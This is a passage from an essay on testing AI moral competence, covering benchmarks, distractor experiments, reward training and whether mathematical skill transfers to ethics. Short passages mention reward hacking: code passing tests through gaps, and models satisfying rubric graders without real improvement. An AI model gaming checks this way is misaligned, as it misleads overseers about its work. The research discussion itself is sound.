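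Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first is imitation, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. Language models have been trained on the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them, so a model can repeat good reasoning without having done any. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model will get wrong if it guesses what the questioner hopes to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and unusual, complicated family relationships.

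The second difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose building each question with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, and checking which replacements change the answer. In Andriy's case, the verdict should be able to change with the convoy's arrival time, but not with the colour of the man's coat. They also propose repeating each question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

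The third is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, and better test questions can't remove that variation. The Swiss and Italian COVID-19 guidelines differed on longer-term prospects, so a model might need to weigh the same patients differently in Zurich and Milan. Because a model can easily argue for either approach, it is hard to tell whether it has a stable standpoint of its own. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take an international effort. May doesn't think that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

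### Knowing the reasons and acting on them

Lazar is more optimistic, partly because he distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A doctor could explain why the child should come first and then give the medicine to the man because his daughter is a friend. Another might treat the child without hesitation but be unable to say why. Lazar believes that current models have analytical competence for single cases, and supports this partly with results from MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning. He concedes that developing analytical competence may not be the best route to good behaviour, since few people who want to become more ethical begin by studying moral philosophy at doctoral level.

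He thinks the next problem is coherence, meaning that a system's judgements about different cases make sense together. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any decision, so one good justification is little evidence of what it will do next. If its judgements are coherent, its stated reasons are more likely to predict its later choices. This matters most when a situation is unlike anything in the model's training, as an unforeseen disaster could easily be, because nobody can check its behaviour beforehand.

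People are often incoherent too, but Lazar replies that courts, professional bodies and other people's disapproval keep human incoherence in check, and that AI systems need not share human limits. Coherence can't be sufficient, though, because a system that always treated the richest patient first would be coherent. Snoswell and colleagues set four requirements for a reasonable agent: it must be consistent, reach verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to justify them, and make only reasonable mistakes.

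The abstract values that older models endorsed were poor predictors of their judgements of concrete cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, describes a 2024 test of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in which those values explained 1% to 10% of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Lazar and two colleagues have since tested coherence with "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the last. A ladder might run from saving 10 lives to saving 70. They had models choose between each rung and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers saving 20 lives to saving 10 should choose saving 20 over any given alternative at least as often as it chooses saving 10. One model without the later stages of training scored 10% for coherence, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. Coherence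 was higher on subjects close to the models' safety training. Lazar suspects that the character a model gets from training may not extend far beyond the subjects the training covered, but he hasn't yet tested this. The choices were hypothetical, and he doesn't expect them to match what models do in practice.

### What most tests leave out

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts. About half (33) also asked for justifications, and 23 examined whether models pick out or weigh the relevant features, some only indirectly. Just 3 tested whether a model can recognise that it needs more information.

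In 52 of the papers, researchers scored the models' answers against an answer they treated as correct, usually the judgement of experts or of people recruited online. Researchers assessed whether a verdict was reasonable in only 10 papers, though this would be the fairer test for a choice like the one between Ana and Ben. No researchers checked whether the justification a model gave was what had led to its verdict.

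Nearly all the papers also used cases that someone had already tidied up. Kilov and colleagues describe how a writer keeps the details that obviously matter, cuts the rest, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends with a question that presents the case as a dilemma. Readers also assume that a writer mentions things for a reason, so whatever remains looks important. Andriy's written dilemma has most of these features. It even includes the main reason for choosing each patient.

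### Twelve tidy cases and twelve noisy ones

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how much this tidying helps. The first used 12 published cases, including Andriy's, and six models of the time (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3). Each model did the five tasks for every case, and 22 members of the public, recruited online, did them for three cases each. The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people and asked which answer did each task better.

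They used these choices to estimate a skill score for every model and for the human answers. If two scores differ by *d*, raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the human answers on noticing what matters, so raters would prefer its answers about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any task.

The second experiment used 12 new cases from an unpublished collection, which the models could not have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. They recruited another 22 members of the public and 586 new raters, and added a second comparison group of professional moral philosophers. The table lists the models that differed significantly from the public's answers.

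| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek and Claude better | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek worse |
| Weighing | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude better | Claude and Gemini worse |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o better | No difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama better | No difference |
| Recognising missing information | DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini better | Gemini better |

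Claude's result changed most, falling from slightly better than people at noticing to 0.35 below them, which means raters would prefer its answer to a person's about 41% of the time. The models were weak at noticing and weighing, but once they had listed some features, they gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

For each published case, the researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of four to six answers from the public. This favoured the humans, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. It doesn't explain why the results reversed, because the researchers selected the human answers in the same way both times.

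The philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Ordinary people may be just as good at this, or the raters, who were also members of the public, may not have recognised expert work. Style may also have influenced them. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of raters agreed on the better answer (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues 2026, conference version). That agreement is modest, because with about a dozen raters per comparison, the larger side would have averaged about 61% even if they had all chosen at random.

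### A thousand cases with distractors

Lazar now considers 12 cases too few. His group's follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases to cover different moral concerns, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from private life to whole societies.

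The researchers compared each model with itself, because hiring people to judge so many answers would have cost too much and using another model as the judge would have assumed that models already had the ability being tested. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then asked again after adding a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat as a distraction. If the distraction doesn't matter morally, the two lists should mean the same thing.

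To compare the lists, they used software that represents the meaning of a text as a string of numbers. They matched each feature in one list to the most similar feature in the other, and averaged the similarities. As a baseline, they compared each model's lists for unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. Lists for the same case with and without distractions scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on their overall content. A much smaller and weaker model, included as a check, scored close to the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect some failures.

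A model can have a high average score and still miss an important feature. Suppose a model lists five features of Andriy's case, and after a distraction it repeats four of them word for word but leaves out the convoy, which could save both patients. The four repeated features each score 1. If the closest match for the convoy scores 0.6, the average is 4.6 / 5 = 0.92, which is higher than any of the eight models' actual averages. Comparing the second list against the first wouldn't reveal the omission, because all four remaining features have a perfect match.

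Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. A model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would also get a perfect score. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the cases without distractions.

### Why the results differ

The follow-up tested newer models, which may be better at noticing relevant facts. The studies also measured different things. In the 2025 experiments, raters compared the models' answers with people's. The follow-up made no such comparison, so a model that overlooked the same fact with and without distractions would have looked stable. The 2025 experiments also used different cases for the tidy and noisy conditions, so the models may have done worse on the noisy cases because they were new to them or lacked loaded words, rather than because of the irrelevant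 details. The follow-up avoided this problem by adding distractions to the same cases. Running the newer models on the 12 noisy cases and comparing their answers with the same human answers would help to separate these explanations.

A model can also identify the right features and still reach a different verdict when the prompt contains a distraction. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short emotional stories before moral choices and measured how likely models were to choose the option that followed a moral rule. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered that probability by more than 30% on average for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too, so unpleasantness can't fully explain the effect. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was affected less, and in several tests the stories had no significant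 effect. The follow-up used stories from the same collection but had its models only list features, so it can't rule out similar shifts in their verdicts.

The two studies don't establish the claim in Lazar's essay that models beat people, including philosophers, at identifying what matters in written cases. In the only experiment that included philosophers, no model did significantly better than the public at this, and the follow-up had no human comparison group.

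Neither study tested whether a model can notice moral features the way a doctor on a ward has to. Even a noisy case is only a few paragraphs about one decision, and the model is told to look for moral features. Lazar himself thinks that anyone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already done almost all of the noticing. His group has begun to use first-person video, which contains far more irrelevant detail, and has labelled 190 clips by hand. But people still chose where each clip starts and ends.

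He suggests giving a model records of real AI agents in which researchers know something morally relevant happened, and checking whether the model finds it unaided. A comparable test for Andriy's ward would involve giving a model the whole night's charts, messages and delivery schedules, without mentioning ethics, and checking whether it brought up the convoy while there was still time to act.

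## The argument that quantitative skill does not transfer to ethics

Researchers can test ethical judgement directly, but the tests are slow to build and their results conflict. Inferring ethical judgement from something easier to measure would be convenient. AI systems have become extremely good at mathematics, coding and forecasting, where people can check the answers. If this quantitative skill brought ethical skill with it, a hospital could trust a model to weigh one patient's claim against another's based on its mathematics scores.

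The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. AI's quantitative skill comes largely from training on answers that a program can check.
2. Ethical weighing has no such answers.
3. Skill learned from checkable answers does not carry over to questions without them.

Transfer occurs when learning one kind of task improves performance at another. According to this argument, mathematical training does not transfer to ethics. If its premises are true, success in mathematics is no evidence of weighing ethical considerations well. The argument's account of where mathematical skill comes from is mostly right, but its claims about ethics and transfer are too strong, though weaker versions of both are defensible.

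### Training on checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually trains it by reinforcement, in which the model attempts tasks and the more successful kinds of attempt are made more likely. If a program can check which attempts succeeded, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists tasks that suit this method: mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal logic, factual questions whose answers are in a database, and games.

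In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training then adjusts the model according to

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one, and two attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes whatever the model did in the correct attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that such rewards are often less noisy than human preferences, but that successes may be rare on hard problems.

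Nobody has to read the attempts, so a developer can run the process on a huge scale. The main weakness is that an attempt can pass the check without being right, for example when code exploits a gap in the tests.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, credit this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning. Two results from autumn 2026 show how far AI has come in areas where answers can be checked. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, notes that the company had written its results in full in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.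 He had found it with the company's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line".

That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The day after its release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This was quick because a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. So mathematicians could accept the result without trusting Claude or following its reasoning.

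Suppose a model produced an equally long argument for giving a ventilator to Ana instead of Ben, the two patients in the earlier example. The argument would have to assume how much Ana's extra years count against Ben's better chance. A kernel could confirm that the conclusion followed from this and the other assumptions, but not that this assumption was correct.

### Whether weighing has answers to check

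Philosophers and computer scientists distinguished judgement from calculation long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer can calculate a decision but cannot exercise judgement, because judgement draws on what people learn from having bodies and living among other people. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction between reckoning, which is what computers do, and judgement, which also requires commitment to the world that the symbols describe and responsibility for getting it right. A system that only reckons could calculate a person's chance of survival to three decimal places without caring whether that person dies.

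Weizenbaum and Smith may be right about what a judge has to be like. But their arguments don't show that good decisions are impossible to recognise from the outside. A doctor who has stopped caring about her patients can still make a choice that her colleagues recognise as right. (Whether a machine must also decide for the right reasons is a separate dispute.)

A better argument that ethics has no checkable answers comes from philosophers who doubt that anyone can write ethics down as rules. John McDowell, in *Virtue and Reason* (1979), argued that however carefully someone formulates a moral rule, applying it mechanically will be plainly wrong in some cases. A good person recognises those cases without consulting a further rule. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work, explained that rules keep failing because a fact that favours an action in one case can count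 for nothing, or against it, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. A patient's offer to give up her ventilator is normally a reason to let her, but not if her relatives have bullied her into it.

If McDowell and Dancy are right, nobody can write a program that checks ethical verdicts the way Lean's kernel checks proofs. Ethical questions could still have right answers, and McDowell thought that a virtuous person could see what they were in particular cases.

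The impossibility of codifying ethics doesn't rule out machine judgement either, because language models don't work from a list of rules. They learn from examples, as children partly do. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Joris Graff agrees that hand-written rules are too rigid, but he thinks learning from examples is also a problem, because any set of examples fits many patterns. People tend to pick up the intended pattern because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the common needs, activities and reactions within which they learn. A machine might pick up a different one. If it learned from records in which doctors treated children first, for example, it might come to favour the young, the small, or those who arrived with the most relatives.

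Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence, but he allows that they might manage in restricted areas of public morality that demand less sensitivity. These could include routine triage under a protocol, but probably not triage in a disaster that the protocol's writers never imagined. His worry also applies to some extent to language models, although they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people who do share a form of life. How much sensitivity they learn from this writing is an empirical question, and Kilov and colleagues were partly testing it when they added irrelevant details to their cases.

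Ruth Chang's work suggests a more radical difficulty, that even a perfect judge might find no answer. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Suppose neither was. If they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, yet that doesn't seem to follow. Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, and she calls such options "on a par". Ana's and Ben's claims may also be on a par. Someone who can't rank them would probably still be unable to if the ventilator turned out to add one more percentage point to Ben's chance.

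The usual training rewards cannot represent this. They give each answer a single number, whether that is a program's 1 or 0 or a finer score. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if they are equal, any small increase to one breaks the tie. So a developer who trains a model with these rewards on cases like Ana and Ben may teach it to rank one option above the other when neither is better.

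But parity doesn't affect every case. Even if Ana and Ben are on a par, it would be wrong to give the ventilator to someone who will recover without it while both of them die. A checker could accept either of two defensible choices and reject the indefensible ones. It could also test consistency without knowing which choice is right, for instance by changing only the patients' names to see if the verdict changes. Similarly, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions instead of by comparing a model with people.

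People who disagree about the verdict may still agree about what a good answer has to consider. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained models using lists of criteria that experts had written for moral dilemmas. Each criterion had a weight, positive for points a good answer should make and negative for faults. The reward was the weighted share of positive criteria the answer met minus the weighted share of faults it contained, so it ran from −1 to 1. The most successful training method raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, from 0.37 to 0.67.

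Zhang and colleagues had expected ethics to need training methods that preserve a variety of good answers. But the most successful method simply maximized reward, and high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas resembled each other more than high-scoring solutions to mathematical problems did. This similarity need not mean that ethics has a narrower range of good answers than mathematics, because answers that all have to make the same twenty points will tend to look alike, whatever they recommend.

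A second small model, which had learned from GPT-5's grades, graded the answers during training. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on general dilemmas, but only 69% on questions about particular ethical theories. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such grading criteria remain a stand-in for what people want. A model may learn to satisfy the grader, for example by naming everyone a decision affects, without getting better at deciding whose interests should prevail.

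Ethical weighing can therefore be partly checked. Some verdicts are clearly wrong, consistency is testable, and graders can assess much of the reasoning. But no program can check how much one legitimate consideration should count against another, and people often have to decide this in a shortage.

### What carries over from mathematics

Even if a large part of ethics has no checkable answers, training on mathematics could help by teaching something more general. Yin and colleagues tested this for ordinary conversation, which also lacks an answer key. Developers usually train models for conversation by collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers and training a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

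Yin and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The table includes three of their tests. The conversation score is the percentage of comparisons in which another AI model judged the copy's answer better than that of an early version of GPT-4.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
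| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a checking program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics, with a program that checked the answers, raised the conversation score by 37.7 points, about 71% of the gain from training on conversation. On a second conversation test, the share was about 45%. So skill learned on questions with checkable answers partly carries over to questions without them.

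But the improvement levelled off. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 65.0 for conversation, so more training of the same kind apparently didn't close the remaining gap.

The last row of the table also complicates the claim that quantitative skill comes from checkable answers. The copy trained on conversation never saw a reference answer, yet it improved at mathematics and coding about as much as the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may encode something about correctness and good reasoning. On the hardest competition problems, training with the checking program still gave slightly better results (14.3% against 11.7%). These were small models, and training for research-level mathematics may work differently.

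Conversation is also very different from ethical judgement. The experiment never required a model to choose between two people's claims. A model can please a judge by following instructions and avoiding mistakes in its reasoning, and both would help with a triage decision too. But researchers still have to test whether models that are better at mathematics are also better at choosing between competing claims.

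### MoReBench and its reanalysis

The most cited evidence is *MoReBench*, a test of moral reasoning that researchers from the University of Washington, Scale AI and several other institutions released in October 2025. In some of its 1,000 scenarios a model advises a person, and in others it has to act itself, for example as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set.

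Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. Suppose a triage scenario had four criteria: +3 for comparing the patients' chances without treatment, +2 for considering who depends on them, +1 for suggesting a second opinion, and −3 for recommending a false entry in the records. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 9. An answer that forgot the dependants but did everything else right would earn 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 points, for a score of 78.

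The scoring does not depend on which option an answer recommends. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. So it is possible to grade moral reasoning without an agreed verdict.

The researchers then graded the thinking of 14 models, the text a model produces before its final answer, on the 500 scenarios they planned to make public. They compared the results with the models' scores on tests of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216 for thinking and from −0.115 to 0.429 for final answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the other tests do not predict moral reasoning. They also found that models met about four-fifths of the criteria for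 avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those for logically integrating different considerations, which is the part closest to weighing them.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. All 14 were also recent reasoning models, which probably differ less in mathematical skill than a broader selection would, and a narrow range tends to hide a relationship. For models whose developers keep the thinking private, the researchers often had only a summary to grade. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst at logical integration, meeting 26.9% of the criteria. But it came first among the 13 models that Zhu and Lazar (2026) scored on open-ended answers to the same scenarios in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Its low score for thinking may partly reflect how much of that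 thinking Google shows.

Scores on some older ethics tests did rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports correlations between models' overall capability and their scores on ETHICS, a set of short moral questions. For questions about justice, the correlation was 68% among models without chat training and 51% among chat models. For questions about duties, it was 46% and 39%. Capability therefore seems to matter more for some kinds of moral question than for others.

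Zhu and Lazar's main objection to *MoReBench* is that the experts and the models did different tasks. The experts listed what a good analysis should contain, but the models wrote one analysis, which would leave some points out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the scenarios, and had an AI judge check how many of the experts' points appeared in those lists.

| Models | Experts' points in the model's list | Score for an open-ended answer |
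|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9 |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4 |

They also questioned the experts' criteria. Under the benchmark's own instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 examined all 11,450 criteria for the public scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes. Together they rewrote 44% of the criteria because they were too specific. The tested models' average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

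That rise alone doesn't show that the original criteria were unfair, since a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. An expert may have been specific because the specific point separates a good analysis from a passable one. Zhu and Lazar also used AI models to select which of the experts' criteria to rewrite, although they chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of three judges they compared. The comparison of lists used the original criteria, so it avoids this problem and is better evidence that the first results understated the models' knowledge.

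The small models' results are harder to interpret. These models captured 81% to 86% of the experts' points, almost as many as the frontier models, though they are far weaker at mathematics. One explanation is that ethical knowledge comes from text. People write constantly about promises, fairness and what parents owe their children, so even a small model has plenty to learn from. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation by describing a way to draw moral judgements out of models trained only to predict text, without human-labelled answers. On everyday moral questions, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for one small model and from 67% to 96% for another. If this explanation is right, the non-transfer argument is correct that ethical knowledge doesn't come from quantitative skill, but that is no reason to think models lack ethical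 knowledge.

The other explanation is that the test separates models poorly. The AI judge only had to decide whether a point appeared in the list, and a long list of sensible generalities might cover most of what an expert wrote. Grading a list that a model had written for a different scenario would help check this. If that list also covered most of the experts' points, the high scores would mean very little. The rewritten criteria may have the same problem, since a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 89.0 under them and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9.

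The two groups did differ on the open-ended answers, by about 10 points or more. But this gap may have more to do with how developers train models to write answers than with size or mathematical ability. Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer small model, scored 72.4 on its open-ended answers to the full public set, slightly above GPT-5.4's 70.2. Zhu and Lazar similarly suggest that a model acquires moral concepts when it learns from text, and that later training affects how well it uses them.

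Both explanations are probably partly true, but neither gives a hospital much information about how well a model weighs considerations. A model could list every consideration for Ana and for Ben and still have no sensible view of how they compare. Zhu and Lazar think their results show some ability to weigh, but they accept that their method can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the reasoning behind it. They also point out that nobody had given people the same open-ended task, so it is unclear whether a score of 60 is good or bad by human standards.

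The comparison of what the models and experts each left out gives a further reason for caution. In 100 scenarios, the lists by 11 models contained 2.26 times as many unmatched points as the experts' lists. But the largest group of these points concerned practical wisdom and framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The experts more often raised general duties and effects on institutions or careers that the models had missed. In a crisis, overlooking an effect on an institution could matter a great deal, for example if a rule for allocating ventilators would make nurses refuse to come to work.

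### How step-by-step reasoning changes moral verdicts

Training on checkable answers also teaches models to reason at length before they respond. If this reasoning improved their moral verdicts, mathematical training would be helping with ethics indirectly. The reasoning does change some verdicts, but it is hard to establish whether it improves them.

Much of the evidence comes from two standard dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total benefit, typically approve of both actions. In an earlier experiment, researchers found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, and asked whether better reasoning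 might produce a "utilitarian turn".

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four recent OpenAI models with varied wording. In the trolley problem, GPT-4o had looked less utilitarian because it often refused to answer when asked "Should I...?", but all four models gave utilitarian answers when asked whether the action was morally permissible. In the footbridge case, reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian, but they still often refused to answer or gave a non-utilitarian answer. An experimenter who tried only one wording could have mistaken refusals for a moral view.

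Comparing a model with itself is a cleaner test than comparing it with other models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off, or at the minimum setting instead of off for one model. Between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The ethical theory a model named as the basis for its verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some of these changes may be noise, because verdicts also varied between repeated runs in the same mode, on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios.

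Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 out of 10 possible pairs of models agreed; with reasoning, the average was 6.7. This increase is weak evidence that reasoning leads the models towards the truth, because Madur picked out those 21 scenarios for the models' disagreement, and some movement towards agreement was likely on a second attempt anyway. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement hardly changed. The result for the disputed scenarios is also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

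Reasoning may do more for consistency. Madur varied details such as race, age or occupation in ten sets of three otherwise identical scenarios. DeepSeek's model gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten sets without reasoning and in one with it. For GPT-5.5, the number of inconsistent sets fell from two to one. Sound allocation requires treating like cases alike, so this would be a real improvement if it held up in a larger sample.

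A model's stated reasons also depend on whether it gives them before or after it decides. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards. A hospital that asked for an explanation only after the decision might therefore get a different kind of justification than if it had asked the model to reason first.

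Samway and colleagues found no significant overall relationship between a model's general ability and its balance between reasons based on consequences and reasons based on duties. But more capable models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size, and more to duties when the groups were equal. Many people think about triage in a similar way, counting lives when the numbers differ and turning to fairness when they don't.

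*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* found that models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while those with it favoured calculating consequences or applying rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy. The paper treats this shift as a move away from human values. Whether it counts as progress depends on the standard, since intuitions can be wrong and crisis standards of care already call for doctors to override some of them to save more people.

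Reasoning can also make models less likely to act against their own moral judgements, an effect that is easier to call an improvement. Some models act this way, especially under pressure. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested two such models, which either thought about what was at stake before acting or did an equally long task unrelated to morality. In OLMo-3, moral deliberation reduced the tendency to choose the violating action to about 72% of its level after the unrelated task. In Llama 3.1, it reduced the tendency to about 30%. The proportions were almost the same when the researchers removed the pressure. About a third of the effect in OLMo-3 came from just naming the relevant norm.

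Deliberation therefore seems to bring a model's actions closer to its judgements, which matters for any system that will dispatch ambulances itself. But if the model judges that patients over 60 don't deserve ventilators, deliberation will only make it more likely to act on that judgement.

### Where the argument applies

The non-transfer argument concerns weighing rather than estimating. Developers can train models to estimate by using patients' outcomes as the correct answers. A patient's chance of survival without the ventilator is harder to learn from records, but this is a statistical problem that quantitative skill helps with. The distinction is consistent with Yamin and colleagues' study of emergency referrals, in which the models estimated well but differed widely in their weighing.

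Quantitative skill can also correct some mistakes that look ethical. A doctor who chose Dev, the patient who would probably live without a ventilator, might have good values but be calculating the wrong thing. Mathematics can also show that a set of values contradicts itself, as Echenique and colleagues did for an abrupt switch to crisis priorities, but it gives no basis for choosing between two sets of values that are both consistent.

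Even without any transfer, success in mathematics could be weak evidence of good ethics, because the two might have a common cause. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. A developer with the money and expertise to build a capable model can usually afford that training as well. But the connection would break if competition led a company to cut its spending on safety, or if someone removed the safety training from a published model. The model would keep its mathematical skill, so a hospital relying on its mathematics scores would have no warning of the change.

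Some philosophers expect a closer connection between intelligence and ethics. Socrates thought nobody who knows what is good does wrong, and some moral realists think a more intelligent agent would discover more moral facts and be moved by them. Others hold the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, who defends it, asks how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The experiments on language models don't settle this dispute, because developers have trained the models on human writing and deliberately shaped their values.

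If quantitative skill does not transfer to ethics, machines could still have ethical skill, just as people can judge whom to treat first even though a brilliant mathematician may do it badly. The skill would have to come from another source, such as human writing, people's feedback or expert criteria, and it would need its own tests. Those tests would have to include cases like that of Ana and Ben, in which a model must compare considerations as well as list them.

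## The argument that behavioural competence is enough

Tests of that kind would judge a model by its answers. Some philosophers think that a hospital has no need to look further. If a system reliably makes acceptable decisions in the cases it actually meets, it has behavioural competence, and in their view this is enough for practical ethics, even if the system has no idea what a death is. Applied to allocation, the argument goes like this:

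1. Whoever allocates a scarce resource owes the people affected a sound decision, and owes them no particular state of mind behind it.
2. The soundness of a decision depends on the decision itself and on the reasons people can give for it, not on whether the decision-maker inwardly understands those reasons.
3. A machine could make sound decisions reliably.

It follows that a machine could give Ana, Ben and their families everything the hospital owes them, whatever goes on inside the machine. The families may also want someone to be accountable for the result, but that depends on who has authority over the machine. The dispute about the machine itself concerns premises 2 and 3. Someone could agree that soundness doesn't require inner understanding and still doubt that any machine decides soundly often enough.

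### From Turing's test to functional morality

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if judges who question it cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, with questions about right and wrong, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen recalled that he had begun by asking whether a computer could work out what theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require.

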